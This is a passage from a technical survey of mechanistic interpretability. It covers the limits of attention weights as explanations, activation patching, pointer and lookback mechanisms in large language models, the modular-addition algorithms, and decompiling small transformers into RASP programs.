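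This method can find only the kinds of match that the researcher has defined. Even in the artificial task, when the head had enough dimensions, it split each code further into independent components and matched them one by one, instead of using the units that Lee and colleagues had defined.

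## When does a convincing attention pattern mislead?

Much of the case against reading attention weights as explanations dates from 2019 and concerns recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and update a running vector. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such networks on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each network processed the text in both directions, so each word's vector depended on its whole context. A single attention layer then averaged these vectors, and a final layer made the prediction from the average.

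### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace kept a trained network's word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. In a scathing film review, the network attended strongly to "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Another set of weights, which favoured "was", gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006.

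For each text, they then searched for the attention weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, the new weights barely overlapped with the old ones. The exception was when a network detected diabetes in a hospital record. Changing the weights then usually changed the output, perhaps because a few words in the record are enough to identify the disease.

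Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, instead set the largest attention weight to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1, in networks that attend over the sentences of a document. The predicted class stayed the same in roughly 86% to 91% of documents, depending on the dataset, partly because many documents have several sentences that reveal their topic. The weights did carry some information. In 8% to 12% of documents, removing the largest weight changed the class and removing a random one did not, while the reverse happened in under 3%.

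Next, Serrano and Smith removed items one at a time until the model's predicted class changed. They compared two orders, one by attention weight and one by gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. In 10 of the 16 models that gave words or sentences some context before the attention layer, removing items in gradient order took fewer removals for most texts.

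Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights came from a separate search for each text, not from a trained network. The network reduces an average film review of 179 words to one number, so it is not surprising that many weightings give the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

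For a fairer test, they trained new networks to match the original's predictions while attending differently. Each network now had to produce the alternative attention weights for every text with a single set of parameters. They also gave each set of attention weights to a simple network that processes every word without its context, to test whether the weights pick out informative words. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

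| Task | Original | Uniform weights | Trained to attend differently | Simple network, original weights | Simple network, alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentiment of short sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

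Whole networks therefore do have alternative attention patterns, as Jain and Wallace had suspected. Less extreme alternatives matched the original on all four tasks, including diabetes. But on three tasks, the alternative weights worked poorly in the simple network, probably because a recurrent network can carry the evidence to whichever word it attends to, while the simple network receives only the word itself.

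The column for uniform weights shows that some tasks depend little on attention. Uniform weights lowered the score by less than 0.01 on two other tasks, sorting news articles and newsgroup posts by topic, so Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded both from the debate. They also trained eight networks from different random starts. The attention weights for patients without diabetes already varied a great deal between these networks, so an alternative pattern for those patients is less remarkable.

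*From recurrent networks to transformers.* These results carry over to transformers only in part. In the recurrent networks, information has already moved between words before the attention layer computes its one weighted average per text. A transformer uses attention to move that information, so changing one layer's patterns changes the input to later layers, and other heads may compensate. Serrano and Smith themselves warn that self-attention and multi-head attention could behave differently.

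The task also matters, because a yes-or-no classifier can reach its answer in many ways, while a head that retrieves "Kyoto" must bring back something specific. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling the weights changed the output of Jain and Wallace's question-answering network far more than that of most of the classifiers. In the published examples where the search found alternatives for question answering, the weight had moved to another occurrence of the right word.

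Still, a single transformer head has plenty of freedom in principle. A second row of weights $a'$ gives exactly the same output as $a$ if

$$\sum_{j \le i} a'_{ij}\, v_j = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

If each value vector has 64 entries, a change in the attention weights must satisfy 64 equations to leave the head's output the same, and one more to keep the weights summing to 1. With 1,000 positions, the weights can therefore change in at least 935 independent directions without affecting the output. These directions span what is called a null space. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, lists a correction based on this null space, by Brunner and colleagues (2020), among the attempts to repair raw attention weights.

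For retrieval, this freedom to change the attention weights without changing the output is smaller than it looks. Suppose the value at "Kyoto" has a component of size 2 in some direction, and no other value has any component in that direction. The head's output in that direction is then twice the weight on "Kyoto", so any attention row that produces the same output must give "Kyoto" the same weight. Values in real models overlap, so this constraint is only approximate. Weight can move freely mainly between positions with interchangeable values, such as two mentions of Kyoto.

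Researchers can check for this kind of error by imposing a different attention pattern inside the model and running the later layers, as Timkey and Linzen did with the subject heads in GPT-2 small. If the prediction hardly changes, the original pattern did not determine it. Retraining the model from other random initializations shows whether the pattern was specific to one training run.

### Large weights on small or opposing values

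Attention sinks show that a head can attend heavily to a position and write almost nothing from it. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi and colleagues therefore propose measuring the length of the weighted vector that a head writes from each position:

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j \rVert = a_{ij}\, \lVert W_{OV}\, x_j \rVert$$

In this invented example, the two measures put different positions first.

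| Position | Weight | Length of the vector at full attention | Length after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "Kyoto" | 0.08 | 5 | 0.40 |
| A comma | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

The first token has eleven times as much weight as "Kyoto", but "Kyoto" contributes a vector more than four times as long. Comparing the lengths of the contributed vectors makes it unnecessary to decide whether to exclude the sink.

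The length can mislead too. Suppose the vectors at all positions share a component $c$ and differ only in a remainder $d_j$. Because the weights sum to 1, the head's output is

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(c + d_j) = c + \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, d_j$$

The head writes $c$ whichever position it attends to, so a long $c$ makes every position look important without affecting which one matters. Subtracting the average vector before measuring the lengths removes $c$.

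The length of a head's output vector also doesn't show whether the head raises or lowers a token's logit. A copy-suppression head, which McDougall and colleagues described in 2023, attends to an earlier token and lowers that token's logit. The Negative Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small do this to the correct name. Such a head would score very well as a retriever on top-1 accuracy, average attention weight on the target and vector length.

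A head can help the model by lowering the score of an earlier token. In "She took the train from Kyoto to", other heads may raise the score of "Kyoto" because it has just occurred, and a head that lowers it makes a sensible destination more likely. An annotator who marked "Kyoto" as relevant to the next word would be right, but the head does not retrieve it as the answer.

For copy-suppression heads, the signed contribution $\phi_{ij}$ to the logit of the attended token is negative, which reveals the error. Ablation is a second check, since removing such a head should raise that logit. Attention weight alone is enough only when the OV circuit's contribution doesn't depend on the position, in which case the write-aware score of Gema and colleagues reduces to an attention-based one. In some of the current models they tested, though, attention alone picked out important heads about as well as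 the write-aware score, or better.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports a case where attention weights were nearly the same whether the model succeeded or failed. The researchers told a language model not to use a certain word and measured attention at the point where it either used or avoided the word. On prompts with a strong pull towards the word, its mention in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The forbidden word thus received more attention than "Do not" in successes as well as failures, but someone who examined only the failures might have blamed them on that difference.

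These figures are averages over all heads, so a few heads could differ between success and failure without changing them much. An average of 0.011 could come from about one head in ninety attending only to the forbidden word while the others give it no attention. Testing individual heads would require swapping their values or outputs between a success and a failure on closely matched prompts.

### The attended position may hold another word's information

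A head that puts a large weight on "Kyoto" reads the residual stream at that position, where earlier layers have added information from other words. The weight alone therefore doesn't show that the head uses the word "Kyoto" itself. Brunner and colleagues (2020) raised this objection for transformers, and the experiments on recurrent networks show how much such mixing can matter.

Jain and Wallace compared their recurrent networks with a simpler kind that processes each word on its own before the attention layer. In both kinds, they ranked the words by attention weight and by gradient, then measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For newsgroup posts about baseball, the average τ was 0.07 in the recurrent network and 0.79 in the simpler one. For questions that require combining two facts from a short story,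 the averages were −0.02 and 0.68. In the simpler network, a word can affect the prediction only through its own position, so its attention weight scales its influence.

Serrano and Smith varied the amount of mixing. Some of their networks gave each word context from the whole text, some gave it context from only the two words on either side, and some gave it no context. In the networks with whole-text context, they often had to remove a large share of the positions before the predicted class changed, even in texts of hundreds of words. The class changed after far fewer removals when the context was limited to neighbouring words, and after fewer still when there was none. In the networks without context, the attention weights ranked positions about as well as the gradients did, or better.

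A transformer's residual stream carries each token's own vector forward, and attention adds information from other tokens to it. But retrieval often depends on the added information. In the example from Gema and colleagues, a head attends to "Eiffel Tower" and raises the logit of "Yuki". The OV circuit is a fixed matrix, and only the text links Yuki to the tower, so the matrix could not produce "Yuki" from the tower's name alone. An earlier layer must already have written something about Yuki at the "Eiffel Tower" position.

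Gema and colleagues also found that the heads with the highest write-aware scores were mostly in late layers in the Qwen3 models and in Gemma-3-27B. Their direct measure tends to give late layers higher scores, but activation patching in Qwen3-8B also pointed to the upper layers. By those layers, many earlier heads could have moved information between positions, so equating a position with its token is especially risky.

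This kind of error can produce both false negatives and false positives. If an earlier head has copied "Kyoto" to the full stop after it, a head that attends to the full stop may retrieve the city and still score zero against the ground truth. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Luger and colleagues traced attention to the word "a" back to an earlier head's attention to the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Conversely, a head may attend to "Kyoto" and pass on only that the sentence was about Yuki.

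Researchers can test what an attended position contributes by patching only its value from a run in which one word is different (say "Osaka" instead of "Kyoto"). If the answer moves towards "Osaka", the position carried information about the city, regardless of which token is there. Changing other words in the same way shows where else the information at that position came from.

### Correct models without a readable pattern

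In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model's attention must show the structure of a task the model has solved. They used bracket languages, in which every opening bracket needs a closing bracket of the same type and pairs must not cross, so "( [ ] )" is valid but "( [ ) ]" is not. The number of brackets still open, called the depth, may not exceed a fixed limit.

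A closing bracket right after the text "( [ ] [" must be "]", because the last "[" is the most recent bracket still open. A program would keep open brackets in a stack and remove each one when its partner arrives. In the readable solution for a transformer, a head similarly attends from the last position to the most recent bracket still open. Earlier researchers had seen such patterns in trained models.

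Wen and colleagues prove that a model can solve the task with uniform attention. For each opening bracket, the second layer uses a value that encodes the bracket's type and depth, and for its partner it uses the exact opposite. With $r$ for round brackets, $s$ for square ones and the subscript for the depth, the values in the example add up to

$$r_1 + s_2 - s_2 + s_2 + r_3 - r_3 = r_1 + s_2$$

Only the two open brackets remain. The feed-forward block then computes that the deeper one is square and must close first. The model also needs a special start token, because uniform attention would otherwise give the same average for a text and for that text written twice.

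*The condition.* Many other patterns work too, and the main theorem describes them. It covers transformers with two layers in which the first layer's output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and depth. Let $s(x,o)$ and $s(x,c)$ be the second layer's scores for an opening bracket and its partner when the model reads from a closing bracket $x$. If the model predicts optimally on texts of every length, the difference

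$$s(x,o) - s(x,c)$$

must be the same for every such $x$. This is the balance condition. It restricts only the two scores within a pair, so a head can favour one type of bracket, one depth or none at all. Uniform attention satisfies it because the difference is always zero.

The proof adds more and more copies of a matched pair to a text. A matched pair never affects which bracket may come next. Suppose its two brackets together add a vector $u$ to the attention output before normalisation. After $\beta$ copies, the output is $v + \beta u$, where $v$ comes from the rest of the text. Normalisation keeps only the direction, which approaches that of $u$ as $\beta$ grows, whatever $v$ is. The model then can't identify which bracket was left open, so $u$ must be zero. The two brackets' contributions can cancel at every reading position only if the ratio of their weights is the same everywhere,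 which gives the balance condition.

The necessity proof also assumes that no bracket's value vanishes under normalisation. In the other direction, the theorem shows that balance is enough for a suitable choice of first-layer vectors and a feed-forward block with six layers. A second theorem extends the idea to near-optimal models, in which a matched pair can have only a small effect that shrinks with the length $N$ of the text. But it requires a loss below

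$$\left(\frac{q(1-q)}{k^2}\right)^{N} \varepsilon$$

where $k$ is the number of bracket types, $q$ is the probability of an opening bracket and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. With two types, $q = 0.5$ and a length of 33, the factor in front of $\varepsilon$ is about $2 \times 10^{-40}$. No ordinary training run comes near that, so the evidence about trained models has to come from experiments.

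Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on texts of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types nested up to four deep. All the models predicted the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most did not have the readable pattern, and their patterns varied with the random start. Across 40 starts, the average squared difference between two patterns on a test text was 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Fixing the first layer to output only bracket type and depth reduced the difference to 0.24, so a tighter architecture can make the learned pattern much more predictable.

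However, these models had not learned the general rule. Their accuracy was far from perfect on texts of 400 to 500 brackets, though an extra training term that encouraged balance improved it. A model that has fully learned the rule can also have an uninformative pattern, because the uniform solution is correct at any length.

A third theorem, about single weight matrices, shows that setting some of the weights in a sufficiently large random transformer to zero can make it approximate any given smaller transformer. Two models that compute different functions can therefore contain an identical matrix, so inspecting one matrix isn't enough to determine what a whole model does. The theorem proves that such pairs exist, but doesn't show that training produces them.

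The bracket models can still be understood. The uniform solution is fairly simple once one looks at the values and the feed-forward block as well as the attention pattern. One can also test the behaviour directly. Inserting a matched pair should leave the prediction unchanged, and changing the type of the last open bracket should change it. A diffuse pattern in one layer does not show that the model fails to track open brackets.

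The construction depends on every irrelevant bracket having a partner that cancels it, and the filler around a hidden fact in ordinary text does not come in such pairs. With uniform attention over 10,000 tokens, the fact would contribute one part in 10,000 of the average, and the rest of the model would have to recover it from that. Concentrated attention is therefore a more natural solution for long-range retrieval than for brackets, though several heads could still divide the work differently from one training run to the next.

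## What do attention patterns reveal about the learned algorithm?

The bracket models' attention patterns don't show how they solve their task, and even a sharply concentrated pattern could be produced by several algorithms. It is therefore safer to start by writing down each procedure that would solve the task and working out where every layer would have to read to follow it. The next step is to look for inputs on which the procedures read from different places or give different answers. If the model behaves as only one procedure predicts, the last step is to change something that procedure passes from layer to layer and check that the answer changes as the procedure predicts.

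### Lookup by order and lookup by content

A model given the text "Ann has the cup, Bob has the key. Who has the key?" could find the answer in at least two ways.

- *By order.* Early layers label the clauses "first" and "second". The question picks up the label at the earlier "key", which is "second". The last position then attends to the person with that label.
- *By content.* At the earlier "key", a head attends to "Bob" and stores a reference to him. The question picks up this reference, and the last position attends to the person it refers to.

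With either algorithm, the question attends to the earlier "key" and the last position attends to "Bob", so we can't use these rows of the attention pattern to distinguish the two. Only lookup by content needs the earlier "key" to read from "Bob", but heads attend to nearby words for many reasons, so attention from "key" to "Bob" wouldn't by itself show that the model uses lookup by content.

Patching can test whether the last position's residual stream holds a label for the clause's position or a reference to Bob. Swapping the clauses in the original text gives "Bob has the key, Ann has the cup. Who has the key?" The answer is still Bob, but the key is now in the first clause. We can then copy the last position's residual stream, at some middle layer, from this run into the run on the original text. If the copied stream holds the label "first", the model will retrieve the name from the first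 clause of the original text and answer "Ann". If it holds a reference to Bob, the model will still answer "Bob".

The answer "Ann" would be strong evidence for lookup by order, because the model wouldn't give that answer for either text without the patch. The answer "Bob" is harder to interpret, since the stream might already hold the finished answer or might not hold anything relevant yet. Using new names in the second text ("Cal has the key, Dan has the cup") removes some of this ambiguity.

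| What the copied stream holds | Answer if the second text names Bob and Ann | Answer if it names Cal and Dan |
|---|---|---|
| The label "first" | Ann | Ann |
| The finished answer | Bob | Cal |
| A reference to the person | Bob | No such person in the original text |
| Only what the texts share, such as "key" | Bob | Bob |

### Models trained on one task

In small models, researchers can often list every plausible procedure. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences that each came from a different Markov chain. At first the models gave every token the same probability. They then learned to predict each token from how often it had occurred in the sequence, and later switched quickly to predicting it from how often it had followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

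These two strategies disagree about what follows the sequence A B A B C C C A. Counting single tokens gives B a probability of 2/8, less than A or C, but counting pairs gives it a probability of 1, because B followed A both times. A head that counts single tokens should attend evenly to all eight positions, while an induction head that counts pairs should put half its weight on each of the two Bs. An even pattern halfway through training may therefore come from a head that counts single tokens, which already works fairly well, rather than from one that has learned nothing. Edelman and colleagues also found evidence that this simpler solution may delay the final one.

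In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a harder problem. Their transformer reads the edges of a 16-node tree in shuffled order, then a goal node and the root, and must write the path from the root to the goal. It has six layers with one head each. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

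To choose the first step, the model has to work out which branch contains the goal. Searching backwards from the goal is simpler than searching forwards from the root, because every node has only one parent, while a forward search would have to follow several branches. Suppose the edges are 1→2, 1→3, 2→4 and 2→5, and the goal is 5. A forward search would start by attending to 1→2 and 1→3, whereas a backward search would attend to 2→5 and then to 1→2.

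The trained model searches backwards:

1. The first layer copies each edge's starting node to the position of its end node. It also copies the goal to the last position.
2. The second layer's head attends from the last position to the edge that ends at the goal, and reads the goal's parent.
3. Each later head does the same with the node that the previous head found, so the model climbs one level per layer.

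Brinkmann and colleagues call these heads deduction heads. A deduction head reads what came before the earlier copy of a token, while an induction head reads what followed it. The model has five layers after the first, so it can climb at most five edges this way.

The researchers tested this account with causal scrubbing, which replaces a component's output with its output on another input that should encode the same information. If the head in layer 3 encodes only the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that share that node. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100% of its performance after such replacements, on a scale where 0% corresponds to giving every token the same score. This is stronger evidence than an ablation because it tests what the head's output encodes as well as whether the model depends on it.

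For longer paths, the account holds only for the first four layers. The model also climbs from other nodes in parallel and stores these partial paths at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas. Patching those positions after layer 4 had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect on paths of five, and a clear effect on longer paths.

The last two heads also provide a fallback, and their attention pattern alone would be misleading. They attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. When the model is at node 1 in the small tree, the heads don't attend to 1→2 and 1→3, the edges it has to choose between. They still influence the choice because, through their OV circuits, each edge they attend to lowers the logit of its end node and raises the logit of its starting node. Edges 2→4 and 2→5 therefore lower the logits of 4 and 5, raise the logit of 2, and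 leave the logit of 3 unchanged. As a result, the model favours the child that has children of its own, which is a reasonable guess when the goal is too far away to reach by climbing.

Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the training prompts were shuffled. The model might store information at other positions if the edges were listed in a different order. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same task theoretically, using a one-layer transformer that first writes out the path from the goal to the root and then reverses it, so that a longer output takes the place of extra layers.

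### Pointers in a large language model

The order label in the example about Ann and Bob is a pointer, meaning that it indicates where to find the answer without containing it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found pointers of this kind in Llama 3 70B. They gave the model stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one of the characters believes a container holds.

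In one story, the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the answer is "coffee". A second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so the answer is now the first drink, "tea". The researchers copied the last position's residual stream from the second story into the first, one layer at a time, in 80 such pairs. With patches between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. With patches after layer 56, it always answered "tea". The stream must therefore hold a label for the drink's order at the earlier layers and the drink itself at the later ones, so the model uses the label to look up the drink somewhere between layers 52 and 56.

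Prakash and colleagues call this step a lookback. Earlier layers copy the same label to two places, the position that holds the information and the later position where it will be used. A head then matches the two copies through its query and key, and its OV circuit copies the information to the later position. The model does this twice, first matching the labels of the character and the container to find the drink's order label, and then using that label to find the drink.

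Because a lookback needs two matching copies, patching only one can fail to reveal it. Some stories state whether one character can see what the other does. When the researchers patched this sentence's positions to change "cannot" to "can", the answer changed only if they patched between layers 10 and 23. Patching the question and answer positions instead worked only after layer 31. Patching both sets of positions together worked from layer 10 onwards, including the middle layers where neither patch worked alone. Testing each set separately could therefore wrongly suggest that the information had vanished in those layers.

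The experiments locate the lookbacks by layer rather than by head, and include only stories that the model answered correctly. With two characters, the second character's label could mean either "second" or "last". A method that works for two items might also fail for twenty.

### How the mix changes with the length of the list

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists and found that order alone doesn't explain retrieval from them. They studied nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their design separates three kinds of pointer:

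- A *positional* pointer refers to a place in the list.
- A *lexical* pointer refers to the word in the question, so the model looks for whatever goes with that word.
- A *reflexive* pointer refers directly to the answer's own token in the list.

In one example, the original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. The second text pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is what Ann loves. Copying the last position's stream from the second run into the first gives a different answer for each kind of pointer.

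| Pointer in the second text | Where it leads in the original | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional: second pair | Joe's pair | jam |
| Lexical: Ann | Ann's pair | ale |
| Reflexive: pie | Pete's pair | pie |
| No effect | Tim's pair | tea |

With 20 groups of items, the positional pointer dominated at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the answers in Gemma 2 2B. Many of the other answers came from groups near the right place, as if the pointer were imprecise. The researchers varied the length of the list from 3 to 20 in two of the models, and the pointer became less reliable in the middle as the list grew. This explains why earlier studies with two or three items found that order was enough.

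The model fills the gap mainly with the lexical pointer when the answer comes last in its group, and mainly with the reflexive pointer when it comes first. The causal mask explains the difference. In "Bob has the key", the position of "Bob" can't contain anything about the key, because the key comes later. The model therefore can't find "Bob" by looking for a name marked "has the key". It first has to find "key", get a reference to Bob there, and then follow it. This means the lookup by content in the example about Ann and Bob is reflexive.

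The reflexive pointer, unlike the lexical pointer, requires the question to read from the list before the last position does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by blocking attention links. When the answer came first in its pair, they stopped the item in the question from attending to its earlier copy and the token after that copy in layers 8 to 12, which reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came second, accuracy stayed at 90% even when they stopped the question's item from attending to any of the listed items in every layer.

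In the original design, a patch that produced "pie" could have carried either the reflexive pointer, which leads to "pie", or the finished answer to the second text, which is also "pie". The researchers therefore replaced "pie" in the second text with "cod", which doesn't occur in the original text. Patching at the layer just before retrieval no longer made the model give the second text's answer, as expected if the stream held a pointer with nothing to point to. Patching one layer later did produce "cod".

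They then combined the three pointers in a formula for the score of the item in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i;\, i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers lead to. The positional term is a bell curve that is wider when $i_P$ is in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single group, with a weight that depends on that group's position in the list.

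For Gemma 2 2B on one task, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 means identical distributions. Position alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for giving every item the same probability, partly because it puts all the probability on one item. Replacing the bell curve with a single peak and keeping the other two pointers gave 0.85. These figures compare averages over 150 patched runs for each combination of pointers, so 0.95 doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers.

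As filler sentences between the groups lengthened the text towards 10,000 tokens, the lexical pointer weakened and the positional one became more blurred, especially for groups in the first half. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

### Selecting items by a condition

Different algorithms can produce the same attention pattern. For example, when a model is asked to find the fruit in a list of objects, a head might attend from the last position to "apple". The head might be checking whether each item is a fruit, or an earlier layer might already have marked "apple" as the right item, in which case the head only needs to find the mark.

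Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, distinguished between these possibilities by patching only the query. They ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a prompt that asks for a fruit and saved the queries of selected heads at the last position. They then inserted these queries into a run on a prompt with a different list that asks for a vehicle. The heads attended to the fruit in the new list. They would still have attended to the vehicle if the query only meant "find the marked item", so the query itself must contain the condition.

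Changing one head was often not enough to change the answer, because other heads compensated. The researchers therefore trained a mask to select a small set of heads whose queries together made the model choose the new target. The selected heads' combined attention fell on the items that met the condition, even though the researchers had not used attention patterns to select them. This makes the pattern better evidence than if they had chosen the heads for having it.

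They selected the heads using one kind of condition, object type, and then tested them on other kinds. The table shows how often the patched model ranked the item that met the transferred condition above all the other items in the list.

| Condition | Share of successful transfers |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 0.863 |
| Person's profession | 0.836 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 |
| Person's nationality | 0.504 |
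| Rhymes with a given word | 0.041 |

The heads therefore handle a range of conditions about meaning, but not all of them. Transfer stayed at about 0.8 with seven distractors in the list, and it also worked across languages and list formats.

It worked poorly when the question came before the list. With that order, the question is already in context when the model processes each item, so the model can check the condition then and mark the items that meet it. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the model relies more on this method when the question comes first. The same model can use different algorithms for the same task depending on the order of the prompt, so a conclusion from one prompt format may not apply to another.

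### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. Earlier work had found that small networks do this by representing each number as an angle and adding the angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this the Clock algorithm and shows that some networks learn a different one, the Pizza algorithm.

Both place a number $a$ on a circle at the angle $\omega a$, where $\omega$ sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The Clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two points:

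$$\cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b = \cos\omega(a+b)$$

As *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) explains, the network then rotates the result backwards by the angle of each possible answer to get that answer's logit. The Pizza algorithm starts from the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle:

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega a + \cos\omega b\\ \sin\omega a + \sin\omega b\end{pmatrix} = \cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\\ \sin\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

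On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 at 180°, so their average points towards 210°. Doubling this angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

The length of the average depends on how far apart the numbers are. It is 0.87 for 8 and 6, but only 0.26 for 8 and 3, which are almost opposite. The Clock's result has the same length for every pair, so nearly opposite pairs distinguish the two algorithms. A network that uses the Pizza algorithm can make up for short averages by using several values of $\omega$, because two numbers that are nearly opposite at one value may not be at another. This fits the finding in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks often run several imperfect copies of the algorithm in parallel.

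In both the Clock and Pizza algorithms, the last position has to read from both numbers. An attention head with equal weights computes the average that the Pizza algorithm needs, but a later feed-forward block could still do the multiplication for the Clock. Attention does matter, since networks switched sharply between the two algorithms as the researchers varied network width and attention strength. But identifying the algorithm in a particular network requires examining the embeddings, the feed-forward block and how the logits vary with the inputs.

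Whether these count as two algorithms also depends on the level of description, so researchers who agree about every weight could still disagree on this. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact theorem, for example, the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5 are enough to identify any number from 0 to 14. Each group of neurons in the networks similarly narrows the answer to a rough class, and the groups together identify one number.

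### Turning trained models into programs

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract the procedure from the weights, whereas the studies so far began with procedures that a researcher had thought of. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. One operation selects positions, as the QK circuit does. Another gathers information from those positions, and a third changes each position separately, as feed-forward blocks do.

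The method first rewrites the whole model as a program in a version of RASP with softmax attention. The translation is exact if a linear operation can replace each of the model's normalisation steps. But the program is far too long to read, because it has separate variables for every path through the layers. The method then removes every line that has little effect on the output and replaces the remaining matrices, where possible, with simple rules such as "the key equals the query".

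For two models that find the most frequent character in a text, the full translations into programs had 56 and 16,201,616 lines, and both shrank to equivalent three-line programs. Each program gathers the frequencies of all the characters and uses them as the scores for the answer.

For copying a string in which no token occurs twice, the method recovered a program equivalent to the induction circuit, which no one had specified in advance. The attention pattern accounts for most of this program, but for almost none of the program that tracks brackets. With one type of bracket, nested up to four deep, the model attends equally to every token so far, which gives it the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start tokens. The feed-forward block then allows a closing bracket only if there have been more opening than closing brackets, and allows the text to end only if the numbers are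 equal. The single start token provides the scale, because if opening brackets outnumber closing ones by three, the difference between their shares is three times the start token's share, however long the text is.

Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program matches the model's predictions at every position that matters on at least 90% of test inputs. They trained the models on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens and tested whether they still worked on inputs of up to 150.

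| | Tasks where a model handled longer inputs | Of these, programs recovered | Tasks where none did | Of these, programs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The method found a program for 17 of the 22 tasks on which a model had learned a rule that extends to longer inputs. A recovered program can still differ from the model on up to one input in ten, because the criterion is 90% agreement. Some programs contain a step that no simple rule could replace, so the researchers had to infer its function from examples. The program for sorting numbers has such a step, but its attention is easy to interpret because each position mostly attends to the smallest number larger than the current one.

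Failures to extract a program are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues expected models that can't handle longer inputs to lack a short program. But in their test, the program also had to reproduce such a model's mistakes on long inputs, and those mistakes may be irregular. When they used only inputs of the training length, they could extract programs from some of these models but not from others. The method itself can also fail, as it did for brackets nested up to three deep, where the linear replacement for normalisation didn't work.

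These models were all small, with at most four layers, and used learned position vectors instead of RoPE. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short program, because its training text is so varied. A language model might still contain short programs for particular tasks, and they point to induction heads as a sign that it does.
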